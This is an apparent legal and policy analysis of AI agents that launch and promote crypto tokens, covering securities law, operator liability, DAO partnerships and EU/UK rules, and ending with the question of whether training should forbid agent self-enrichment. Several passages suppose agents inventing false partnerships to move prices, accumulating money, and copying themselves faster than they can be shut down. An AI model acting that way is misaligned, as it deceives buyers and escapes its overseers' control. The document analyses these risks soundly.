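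Finally, a promise is more likely to create an investment contract if it is specific. A plan with milestones, a timeline, named staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit is likely to do so, but a vague statement such as "Big things coming" is not.

An investment contract can also end. Once the issuer has done what it promised, or has publicly and unmistakably given up, later sales of the token are no longer securities transactions. Shaw Walters's announcement that ai16z's token was dead is a very clear example of giving up. If the project had sold its tokens under an investment contract, the announcement would probably have ended that contract, but it would not have excused any earlier failure to register or any false statement to buyers.

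### The Caitlyn Jenner ruling

In *Azad v. Jenner* (2026), the US District Court for the Central District of California addressed in detail whether holders of a celebrity meme coin share a common enterprise. Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete, launched a JENNER token on Solana on 26 May 2024 and another on Ethereum three days later. She received 3% of every trade in the Ethereum token. Her promotion included an AI-generated picture of a crowd with a sign reading "LETS MAKE EVERYONE RICH!" Both tokens became worthless. Lee Greenfield, a British buyer who had lost more than $40,000, sued, claiming that the Ethereum token was an unregistered security.

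Greenfield argued that all holders were in a common enterprise because the value of their tokens rose and fell by the same percentage. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld disagreed because horizontal commonality requires buyers to pool their money. People who separately buy the same thing, hoping its price will rise, are speculating in parallel.

The judge contrasted JENNER with earlier cases over tokens sold by Kik, Telegram and Ripple, which had used buyers' money to develop technology that could make the tokens more valuable. Jenner had only offered to promote hers. She had mentioned using the 3% for buybacks, marketing and a donation to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, but the complaint didn't explain how the buybacks would work or show that buyers' pooled money had paid for any. The same court had reached a similar result in 2025 in *Real v. Yuga Labs*, a case about digital collectibles recorded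 on Ethereum.

Vertical commonality failed because Jenner earned a 3% fee on every trade. She had also paid little or nothing for her own tokens, so she could do well while her buyers lost nearly everything. According to the complaint, this is what happened.

Under this reasoning, an operator who takes a cut of every trade is harder to sue for selling an unregistered security than one who earns money only if the token's price rises. Trading fees are one of the main reasons an operator's interests diverge from those of agent-token holders, and here that divergence counted against the buyers. This seems a backwards way to protect investors, but it follows from asking whether the operator and the buyers profit and lose together.

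Greenfield might have done better in a court that accepts broad vertical commonality, because the price depended heavily on Jenner's efforts whether or not she shared the losses. He would still have had to show that promotion is a managerial effort, which Blumenfeld did not need to decide. Blumenfeld also did not decide whether a British buyer's purchase counted as a US transaction. That question could matter in many agent token cases, since people all over the world buy these tokens.

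On 16 April 2026 Blumenfeld dismissed the securities claim for good, but left Greenfield free to bring his claims for fraud and the return of the fees in a state court. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling because it was made by a single trial judge. Blumenfeld did not rely on the SEC's March release, though he noted that his ruling was consistent with it.

### Can an AI's work be "the efforts of others"?

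This question appears to be open. The SEC and CFTC don't mention AI in their discussion of investment contracts, and the Jenner case was about human promoters.

It should usually be possible to answer this question without deciding what an AI is. Somebody has to configure the agent, pay for its servers, fund it and fix it when it breaks. If an operator promises buyers that its agent will trade for them, the operator is promising to do these things. A fund manager who relies on a trading algorithm is still managing the fund. Similarly, in the beaver case, the animals did the breeding, but the buyers depended on the people who looked after the animals.

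An agent that runs itself may still be doing a manager's work. When it decides which coins to buy, it exercises discretion much as a manager does, whereas a blockchain applies fixed, public rules. An operator might reply that nobody is managing anything, and the March release gives this argument some support. In it, the agencies say that the value of SOL or Bitcoin comes from the automatic operation of a network and not from anyone's managerial efforts. But they also call a system decentralised only if nobody has operational, economic or voting control over it, and an operator who holds the agent's keys or can switch it off has that control.

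The question is hardest when an agent's creator has permanently given up control of it. The courts' usual wording, "those other than the investor", is broad enough to include software. But the wording in *Howey* was "the promoter or a third party", which a judge could read as meaning a person or a company. Even then, a creator who sold tokens before giving up control could be liable for those sales. There might be nobody to register later sales.

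Whether an agent's work is managerial depends more on what it does than on whether it is an AI. Choosing investments or running a business seems to count. Posting jokes about a coin probably doesn't, given the SEC staff's view of hype, and neither does making a payment already set by a smart contract.

### Are an agent's posts the issuer's promises?

There seems to be no direct authority here either, but the March release offers some guidance. In it, the SEC and CFTC define "issuer" to include the issuer's affiliates and agents, in the legal sense of people authorised to act for it. They also refer to an existing SEC rule on who speaks for a company, which covers senior officials as well as employees and agents who regularly communicate with its investors. That rule was written with people in mind, but an AI agent that an operator has put in charge of a project's official account does the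 same job.

If an operator issues a token and presents the agent's posts as the project's own statements, a court would probably attribute those posts to the operator. It shouldn't matter that the operator didn't read each one, much as it wouldn't matter for a company that let a careless employee run its account. The result is different when strangers issue the token. Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT was a third party's statement, unless whoever created GOAT had arranged it.

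An agent might post that its project will open a trading service in March, hire three engineers and pay token holders from the profits, when its operator planned none of this and nobody approved it. Whether such a post creates an investment contract may be the most uncertain question in this area.

If an agent posts a roadmap for its token without its operator's approval, buyers have a good argument that the roadmap still counts as the operator's promise. The Howey test depends on what buyers could reasonably expect, and they can't see which posts the operator approved. They see a roadmap on the project's official account, with the kind of detail regulators look for. An operator who sees the post, leaves it up and keeps selling tokens has arguably adopted it.

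The operator would argue that the agencies require a promise "by or on behalf of the issuer", and that the agent's post was neither. This argument is stronger if the operator had told buyers in advance that the agent makes things up, and if the operator corrected the post within hours. Jenner & Block advises projects to state who may speak for them and which channels are official, so an operator could declare the agent's account unofficial. But a court that looks at economic reality might not accept this if the account was the only place people heard about the token.

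The agencies also treat detail as evidence that an issuer can carry out its plan. This makes some sense for a team that has spent weeks working out a budget, but detail is weaker evidence when an AI writes the plan, because a language model can list milestones, staff and a budget in seconds with no ability to deliver any of them. Such a post might still mislead buyers, but whether the operator is liable for that is a separate question from whether the token is a security.

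### Three cases

An anonymous person creates a meme coin about a goat. An agent with 100,000 followers, whose operator has no connection to the coin, jokes in a post that the goat is its god, and the coin's price then triples.

This coin is almost certainly not a security. Buyers invested money, but it went to the sellers rather than into a common pool, and neither the creator nor the agent promised to build or manage anything. Secret coordination between the creator and the operator could raise questions of fraud, but it would not make the coin a security, because the post still contained no promise of managerial effort.

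An operator sells an agent's token to a thousand people for $1,000 each and puts the money into one wallet. The project's website says that the agent will trade with the money for a year, after which holders can redeem their tokens for equal shares. Each buyer gets $1,500 if the agent turns the $1 million into $1.5 million, or $500 if it loses half.

All three elements of *Howey* are probably present. The buyers have pooled their money, share the results in proportion and depend on trades that someone else has to arrange. The operator made a specific promise on its own website before the sale. The pooling is enough by itself for a common enterprise, even if the operator also charges a fee on every trade, as Jenner did. It would not help the operator if a person secretly made the trades, because the test depends on what buyers were led to expect.

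ai16z closely resembled this case, although its plan for members to advise the AI gives the defence an argument that profits would come partly from the holders' own efforts. The SEC rejected a similar argument in its 2017 report on The DAO, an earlier crypto fund, where it found that token holders' votes gave them little real control.

An agent that sells code reviews creates a token and keeps the trading fees. It promises on its official account to spend half of its revenue on buying back tokens and destroying them.

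Destroying tokens benefits all holders in the same proportion. If someone owns 10 million of a billion tokens, or 1%, and the agent destroys 100 million belonging to other people, that person's share rises to

10 million ÷ 900 million = 1.11%

Every remaining holder's share grows by the same 11%. This answers one of Blumenfeld's objections to the JENNER buybacks, that nothing showed they would affect holders uniformly. But it doesn't establish pooling, because the money comes from customers who want their code reviewed, not from the people who bought the token.

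The source of the agent's working capital could therefore decide the case. If the agent sold tokens at launch and spent the proceeds on servers for its review service, it would have used buyers' money to build a business that supports the token's price. That looks more like Kik or Telegram than JENNER. If the launch raised nothing for the business and the trading fees accumulate in the operator's wallet, a court that followed the Jenner ruling would probably find no common enterprise.

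The buyback may be automatic, as on pump.fun, in which case it hardly counts as a managerial effort. Finding customers and doing the reviews is more likely to count. The buyers would also need to show that the agent's promise is attributable to the operator, which would be easy if the operator had switched on the buyback feature but hard if the agent had come up with the idea on its own. A court could rule either way. A claim based on a vaguer post, such as "some fees will go to buybacks", would probably fail for the same reasons as the claim against Jenner.

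### Bills and rules that could change the answer

Congress has considered replacing much of this analysis with a statute. The CLARITY Act would divide responsibility for crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, depending on the type of asset and how developed its blockchain is, according to Amendment's summary, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. On 15 September 2026, the bill failed to advance in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, with all Democrats and four Republicans against it, CBS News reported in *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). It needed 60 votes. Senators were voting on whether to take up the bill, not on its contents, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

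The CLARITY Act had not passed by 14 November, when Daodu (2026) assessed its chances in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January, supporters will have to start again.

The SEC's proposed *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), announced on 18 August, would let issuers sell tokens under investment contracts without full registration. A start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years if it published certain information in plain prose. Under a second exemption, larger projects could raise up to $75 million a year, but would also have to provide financial statements and regular reports. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) add that the second exemption has a lower tier for offerings of up to $20 million.

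An operator raising $1 million for an agent's business would be well under the $5 million limit. The treasury fund in the second case is just as small but might not qualify. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) explains that the exemptions would cover only tokens that are not themselves securities, and a token that holders can redeem for a share of a fund may well be a security.

The proposal would also let an issuer formally end an investment contract by certifying that it had finished the managerial work it promised, or had permanently stopped, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026). This suits a team that promises to build software and then builds it, but it works less well if the promise was that an agent would keep trading or working indefinitely, because the operator could then end the contract only by switching the agent off or giving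 up the promised work. The SEC took comments until 20 October, and the rules will take effect only if the commissioners vote to adopt them.

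## Who is liable when an agent misleads buyers?

The operator of an agent that misleads buyers is the person most likely to be liable, because courts treat an AI system as a tool rather than someone they can punish. Buyers' chances depend largely on what the operator knew, since a fraud claim requires proof of intent or at least recklessness, although some consumer and advertising rules require neither. No court seems to have decided a case about an agent's false post about its own token, so the best guidance comes from cases about chatbots, crypto organisations and human promoters.

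### Why buyers can't sue the agent

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and be sued, such as a human being or a company. An AI is not a legal person under current US or English law. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* lists four US states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, with laws that deny AI personhood or consciousness or have related provisions. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill of this kind by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

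In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 for wrong information about fares that its chatbot gave a customer, who relied on it when he booked a flight. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission", as quoted by Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The customer won $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Other courts don't have to follow such a small case, but an operator who told misled token buyers that "the AI decided" would be making much the same argument as Air Canada.

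California law now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault, and buyers still have to prove the rest of their case.

An AI agent is probably not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, requires an agent to be a person and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human agent with actual or apparent authority can commit a principal to what the agent says. The operator of an AI agent may be in a worse position than a principal, because words produced with an instrument are arguably the operator's own.

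English law takes a similar approach, according to a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that nobody is automatically liable for an AI's wrongs in the way that an employer often is for an employee's. Buyers would have to show that the operator was at fault or that the agent's words count as the operator's. They might count if the operator presented the agent as its spokesman or later adopted the statement. No English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf.

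### Developers, model providers and launchpads

Buyers who can't find the operator, or who find one with no money, may look for a richer defendant. Under the taskforce's analysis, the developer of a narrow-purpose application is more exposed to liability than the company behind a general-purpose model, because the application's harmful uses are easier to foresee. A company that sells software for promoting new coins would therefore be in a weaker position than Meta, which made the Llama model that Truth Terminal's creator used.

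Product liability is unlikely to help. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit against the developers of a chatbot to proceed after a teenager's suicide. But product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property, not trading losses. In England it probably doesn't cover pure software at all, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

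Launchpads take a share of each trade, so they profit from bad tokens, but they rarely write the misleading posts. In 2023, a federal judge in New York dismissed *Risley v. Uniswap*, a suit by people who had bought scam tokens through Uniswap's liquidity pools. She compared the suit to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody used the car to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld her ruling on the federal securities claims in 2025. The ruling may not fully protect a launchpad that creates the token, sets its opening price and advertises it, because that launchpad is more involved than Uniswap was.

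### When token holders become defendants

Token holders are usually the victims, but holders who help run a project may share its liabilities. This matters most for projects organised as DAOs, as ai16z was, because many DAOs have no company that buyers can sue.

Ooki DAO ran a trading platform that its founders had previously operated through a company. The CFTC alleged that the founders handed control to token holders in 2021 believing this would put the platform beyond regulators' reach. Because the DAO had no office, the agency served legal papers through the website's help chat box and discussion forum, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. Nobody appeared in court. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who defended the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability.

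In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under commodities law. It ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and had its website taken offline. This was a default judgment, so the court assumed the CFTC's factual allegations were true.

The same court examined more closely who belongs to a DAO in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 of the DAO's tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido, which pools customers' crypto to earn rewards on Ethereum, and four investment firms that held its tokens. A company that appeared in Lido's defence argued that Lido was just autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria responded that, according to the complaint, Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had more than 70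 employees, which he called "the actions of an entity run by people".

Under California law, people who run a business together for profit form a partnership even if they don't intend to, and each partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts. Chhabria kept three of the investment firms in the case because they had allegedly helped run Lido. He dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens.

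An earlier ruling about bZx DAO, Ooki's previous name, was harsher. Customers sued for negligence after a hack, and the court accepted at an early stage that all governance token holders might be partners, according to Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023). Neither that ruling nor Chhabria's was a final finding of liability.

These cases pose little risk to owners of ordinary meme coins, who have no vote and no business to help run. A large holder who votes on how to spend an agent's treasury faces more risk. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership* (2024) warns that later buyers who become partners could take on an organisation's existing liabilities.

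*Samuels* also helps buyers who sue over unregistered securities. Chhabria held that Lido's posts about its token's price and new exchange listings could count as urging people to buy, even though Samuels didn't say he had seen them. An agent's constant posts about its token could also count as urging people to buy, if the token is a security.

### Whose intent counts when a model wrote the words?

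The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements about important facts in connection with a purchase or sale. Investors who sue must show that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. They must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss.

Most agent tokens probably fall outside Rule 10b-5 because they are not securities under the SEC's 2026 interpretation. But the CFTC has a similar rule for commodities, Rule 180.1, and courts have treated several crypto tokens as commodities. Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to cheat people over the internet, whatever is being sold.

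A court would look for a legal person's intent to deceive, even if the language model produced text that looks like a plan to do so. In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement under Rule 10b-5 is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. That describes an operator who approves each post, as Ayrey reportedly did for Truth Terminal. An operator who lets the agent post freely may also have ultimate authority, since the operator can change the instructions or close the account, but may not know that a post is false. Under *Lorenzo* (2019), an operator who learns that a post is false and then reposts it would find it hard to escape liability by arguing that someone else wrote it.

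A Singapore court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a trading program sold crypto at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code and up to the time of the trades to decide whether the seller had known of the buyer's mistake. That program always responded to the same inputs in the same way, but a language model can invent a claim that its operator never imagined, so the operator's knowledge may do much less to explain why the model made it.

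The instructions would still be important evidence. An operator who told an agent to "post whatever makes the price rise" could not easily excuse its lies. English law also requires intent or recklessness for deceit, and the taskforce's statement applies that test to whoever developed or used the AI.

Intent is easier to prove when people themselves lie about the AI. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contractors in the Philippines were completing most of them. An operator who advertises an AI fund manager while people choose the trades could face the same kind of accusation, even if every post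 by the agent were true.

### Claims that don't require intent

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act requires anyone paid by an issuer to promote a security to disclose the payment and its amount. Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that she had promoted a token called EMAX without disclosing that she was paid $250,000 to do so. She didn't admit wrongdoing. The SEC has to show only that the promoter didn't disclose the payment, not that the advertisement was false.

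For tokens that aren't securities, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader rule that endorsers should disclose any connection, including payment or ownership, that would affect how people judge the endorsement. Since 2023 the FTC's guides have also covered endorsers that only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. If a project sends an agent tokens in return for a favourable post, the operator should disclose the payment. It is less clear whether the operator should disclose an unrequested gift, but followers would probably want to know about a large one.

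Consumer law also forbids misleading statements. The FTC can act against one that would mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, even if no one meant to deceive. Individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many states have similar laws that let them. Pikabea used New York's and California's laws against ai16z, but the settlement left those claims untested.

Buyers can also sue for careless false statements. According to Lerners, the customer in *Moffatt* had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him wrong information, and that he lost money by relying on it. Token buyers would have the most trouble proving the duty of care because, unlike the airline's customer, someone who buys from a liquidity pool may never have dealt with the operator. US courts are often reluctant to make people pay strangers for purely financial losses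 caused by careless statements.

### A false partnership

Suppose an agent announces a partnership with a large technology company, and the operator knows there is no such deal. The token trades in the pool from the earlier example, which holds $100,000 and 100 million tokens, and the operator owns another 50 million.

For the price to triple, buyers have to spend about $73,000, which gets them about 42 million tokens. The operator then sells all 50 million of its tokens for about $80,000, when they would have sold for about $33,000 without the announcement. After the operator's sale, the buyers could sell their tokens for about $26,000, so as a group they have lost $47,000. Ignoring fees, the operator gained exactly this amount from the lie.

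The buyers have a strong case for fraud. The technology company can confirm that there was no partnership, and the sale suggests that the operator knew the post was affecting the price. It doesn't matter much that a model chose the words, because the operator knew they were false and profited from leaving them up. If the token is a security, the SEC could bring a case under Rule 10b-5. If it isn't, the buyers could still sue for ordinary fraud or under state consumer law, and the CFTC or prosecutors could bring cases.

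The operator might claim to have believed the post. That could be true, because an agent that can send emails might really have been negotiating with other companies. The agent's logs and the operator's messages would help settle whether the operator believed it.

Some buyers would have trouble proving that they relied on the misleading post. A trading bot that bought because the price was rising may never have processed it. In securities cases, courts sometimes presume that investors relied on a false statement because it affected the market price, but only if the market absorbs public information efficiently. The market for a token in a $100,000 pool probably wouldn't qualify.

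### The operator was asleep

Now suppose the agent made up the partnership and posted it at 3 am while the operator was asleep. The operator wakes at 8, deletes the post, publishes a correction and sells nothing.

The buyers may still have lost money to whoever sold during the night. If nobody else had sold, they could have sold their tokens back to the pool for what they paid, less fees. The operator may have gained a little from creator fees. If people bought $73,000 worth of tokens and then sold them back, a 1% fee on each trade would have brought in about $1,460 overnight.

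Fraud would be very hard to prove, because the operator didn't know about the post while people were relying on it. The case for recklessness is stronger if the agent had invented partnerships before and the operator still left it unsupervised. A prompt instructing the agent to "announce exciting partnerships" would also help the buyers' case.

Consumer law is more promising because it doesn't require intent. A negligence claim could focus on the operator's decision to let the agent post without checks. Under the taskforce's analysis, someone who deploys an AI is likely liable for harm it causes autonomously unless that kind of harm was unforeseeable. Language models are well known for making things up, so an operator would struggle to argue that a false announcement was unforeseeable. But buyers would still have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care.

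The operator's legal position gets worse after 8 am. An operator who reads the post, leaves it up and sells at noon has knowingly profited from a lie, which is nearly the same as if the operator had been awake all along.

### When nobody can find or stop the operator

A buyer can win a case and still collect nothing. Marino and Juels point out that a blockchain has no authority that can reverse a payment the way a bank can. An operator can also hide where the money went by using a mixer, a service that combines many people's crypto before paying it out.

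Investigators have the best chance of finding the operator when the operator exchanges the crypto for ordinary money, since many exchanges must identify their customers, though an operator can look for one with lax checks. An agent that spends its crypto directly on computing may never need an exchange, and Qu and colleagues list services that already accept such payments.

Marino and Juels acknowledge that actions on a blockchain can sometimes be reversed or stopped. Participants in Ethereum once agreed to undo a theft, and some smart contracts include a way to halt them. They want researchers to explore similar protections for agents, including spending limits, reversible transactions and wallets that need a person's signature. These protections would have to be in place before the harm, and an operator planning a fraud has no reason to install them.

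An operator may also lose control of an agent without hiding. Qu and colleagues describe a self-sovereign agent, one that pays its own way, adapts to changing conditions and copies itself to new servers. Shutting down one copy doesn't stop the others. If new copies appear faster than people can remove them, the agent persists:

rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns

Qu and colleagues say that no existing agent fully fits this description, but they think one could appear soon. Once an agent has been copied and changed many times, it could be hard to trace a harmful post back to anything the original operator did. Yet launching software that nobody can stop might itself be negligent.

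Qu and colleagues consider giving a token-issuing agent limited legal personality, much as the law does for companies. A court could then fine it, and regulators could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full legal personality could let people avoid blame for what their agents do. They prefer to let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping anyone who helped deploy it or profited from it liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. Seizure would still be difficult without the private key, unless the money was at an exchange or in a stablecoin that its issuer could freeze.

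The way an agent shares its income could help investigators find someone responsible. The agent might keep everything in its own wallet, share a wallet with its developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because they give people a reason to build such agents. Both arrangements also leave records of payments to someone who benefits.

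### The law in the EU and the UK

The EU regulates crypto mainly through the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which covers many tokens whether or not they resemble shares. Someone who offers a token to the public must normally be a legal entity and publish a white paper, a document that describes the project and its risks. Buyers can claim damages if the white paper is misleading. Small offers, including those that raise no more than €1 million in a year, do not need a white paper, so many agent tokens would be exempt.

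MiCA's introduction excludes tokens with "no identifiable issuer", such as Bitcoin, from its rules on issuing, though exchanges and other businesses that deal in them must still comply with the rules for crypto services. An agent can't be the issuer under MiCA, because an issuer must be a person, company or other undertaking. But an operator behind the launch shouldn't qualify for the exclusion just by saying that the AI issued the token. Anonymous operators are harder to deal with. It would be perverse if they could escape the rules by hiding, but enforcing the rules against someone nobody can identify may be impossible.

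MiCA also prohibits market manipulation, including spreading false information about a token when the person knew or "ought to have known" that it was false. That standard is easier to prove than intent, so the sleeping operator might be more easily held liable in the EU than under US fraud law. But this part of MiCA applies only to tokens that trade on a crypto platform that MiCA regulates, or whose issuer or backer has applied for a listing on one. A coin that trades only in a decentralised liquidity pool may not be covered.

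Since October 2023, UK law has generally barred businesses from inviting or encouraging people in the UK to buy crypto unless an authorised firm makes or approves the promotion, or an exemption applies. The rule covers meme coins and promotions from abroad that can have an effect in the UK. An unapproved post urging people to buy an agent's token could therefore be illegal even if it were accurate.

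Breaking the UK rule is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The law also covers people who cause a promotion, so an operator could be responsible for a post that it didn't write. Buyers may be entitled to their money back, although someone who bought from a liquidity pool might struggle to know whom to claim it from. The operator has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to avoid breaking the rule, which would be difficult to show if it had told an agent to promote a token all night without supervision.

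## Should training forbid agents from enriching themselves?

Training should teach an agent not to gather money for itself without its operator's permission. OpenAI has already published a similar rule. A complete ban on self-enrichment would do little for the people who buy tokens, because in most known cases the money went to wallets that people controlled. Limits on wallets and launchpads would probably have changed more of the known cases than any rule trained into the model.

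### Three possible rules

A self-enriching action is an act by which an agent adds to the value of assets that it, or its own project, controls. Earning a fee that goes into the agent's wallet counts, and so does pushing up the price of a coin already there. A developer could train a model to follow any one of these rules:

- **The ban:** the agent never takes a self-enriching action, whoever asks for it.
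- **The permission rule:** the agent takes a self-enriching action only if its operator has authorised it, knowing what the agent will do, how much money it could bring in and who will control that money. Buyers must also learn, before they pay, what the agent and operator own, what they earn from trading and who can spend the proceeds.
- **The fraud rule:** the agent may enrich itself in any way that involves no fraud or deception.

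The rules give different answers to four requests that an agent might plausibly receive:

| Request | Ban | Permission rule | Fraud rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a disclosed token for a client | Allowed if the agent receives nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Promote a token the agent holds | Forbidden | Allowed if the operator agrees and the posts disclose the holding | Allowed if the agent doesn't hide the holding |
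| Raise money for its own servers | Forbidden | Allowed by a method the operator has approved | Allowed by any honest method |
| Accept tokens sent by strangers | The agent may leave them alone but not promote them | The agent reports them and waits for approval | The agent may use them, but must disclose the gift if it discusses the coin |

The ban allows the launch of the client's token if the creator's fees go to the client's address, but forbids it if they go to the agent's. Buyers get the same token, pay the same fees and run the same risk either way.

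For the second request, suppose the agent's wallet holds $10,000 worth of a coin and a post raises the price by 30%, as happened to Russell after Truth Terminal endorsed it. The agent is $3,000 richer on paper without buying anything. The fraud rule would require the agent to disclose its holding if silence counts as deception. It probably should, since readers would judge the post differently if they knew. The fraud rule and the permission rule would then produce much the same post, but only the permission rule would require the agent to ask its operator first.

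Raising money for servers can make an agent less dependent on its operator. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. A Level 1 agent stops when its sponsor stops paying. A Level 2 agent can hold money and cover its own costs, so it can keep running after its operator loses interest, though its host can still shut it down. Under the permission rule, an operator's approval should therefore expire after a fixed time. An instruction to keep a website online also shouldn't count as approval for a token, because the operator may never have thought of one.

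No rule can stop strangers from sending tokens to a public address, so rules can only cover what the agent does afterwards. Under a strict reading of the ban, the agent could even sell the tokens, because a sale exchanges one asset for another of about the same value.

### What developers' documents require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version told models not to pursue goals of their own, including "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". A model could gather resources only to follow its instructions. Another passage listed resource acquisition and deception among high-risk activities that were "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions".

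Both passages had root authority, the highest level, so neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models could override them. But users and developers could supply the authorisation. The Spec called for them to agree with the model on a scope for its work, such as which tools it may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop. One example is a business trip to London, with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to make the bookings. An operator could similarly limit an agent to one token launch and 1 SOL of spending, forbid purchases for the agent's own wallet, and require it to finish today.

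What counts as explicit authorisation is less clear. In Marino and Juels's scenario, the agent is told to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. This instruction authorises it to acquire resources but doesn't mention a token, let alone a pyramid scheme. The 2025 Spec told models to consider the intent behind an instruction and to ask before taking costly steps if the intent was unclear, so a model that followed the Spec should have asked.

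These provisions protected the person giving the instructions. They did not require the model to tell a token's buyers who would profit, so they covered only the first half of the permission rule.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is specifically about money, but some bear on buyers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and minimising harm includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Buyers' losses are a foreseeable consequence of launching a meme coin.

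Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to an earlier version in philosophy and practice, so the limit on gathering resources has probably survived in substance. He also reports that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it, and added a note that models should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. Under that note, an agent forbidden to launch a token also may not ask a service like Clanker to launch one.

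Under the new Spec, models should also remain correctable and not evade monitoring or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. The article adds that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

A total ban would fit poorly with OpenAI's general approach. OpenAI explains in *our approach to the model spec* that it wants models to follow instructions within its rules "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case". It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". By this reasoning, a model shouldn't refuse to launch a lawful meme coin merely because meme coins seem like a bad idea, so OpenAI would have to write the ban into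 the Spec as an explicit rule.

Anthropic relies less on such rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways and should meet a very high standard of honesty. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions concern extreme harms, such as helping to make biological weapons, and don't mention an agent's income. Claude would have to work out from general principles that it shouldn't hide a holding or launch a token its operator hasn't approved. This should lead to the same answer as the permission rule in clear cases, but close cases are harder to predict.

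Both companies also have usage policies for customers, which forbid using the models for fraud or scams no matter who receives the money. They therefore fit schemes run by an operator better than a rule about the agent's own assets would. But an operator who breaks them mainly risks losing access to the model, which is no threat to someone running an open model on rented servers. A ban on fraud also offers little guidance about a token that is honestly described but enriches the agent.

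### The case for a ban

Money is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with bad aims or bad judgement can do more damage if it has some. Marino and Juels argue that access to crypto alone should count as a "dangerous capability", the term safety testers use for abilities that suggest an AI could cause great harm. Testers already put the ability to acquire resources in this category, and an agent can readily use crypto to buy computing and human help. Qu and colleagues' low figure for running one recent model is a dollar an hour. At that rate, $50,000, the size of Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal, would keep an agent running for nearly six years. An agent with enough savings could instead rent more servers and start copies of itself.

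This is a strong argument for keeping large sums out of an agent's unsupervised control. It is a weaker argument against letting the agent earn money, because $50,000 from an operator buys as much computing as $50,000 from a token launch. A cap on the agent's balance would cover money from either source.

Harm done on a blockchain is also hard to reverse. A developer who finds that a model behaves badly can retrain it, but the tokens and contracts it has already issued will remain. This favours deciding before deployment whether to forbid self-enrichment. But a token launched for a client, which the ban allows, is just as permanent as one launched for the agent's benefit, so permanence is a reason to take care over every launch, whoever profits.

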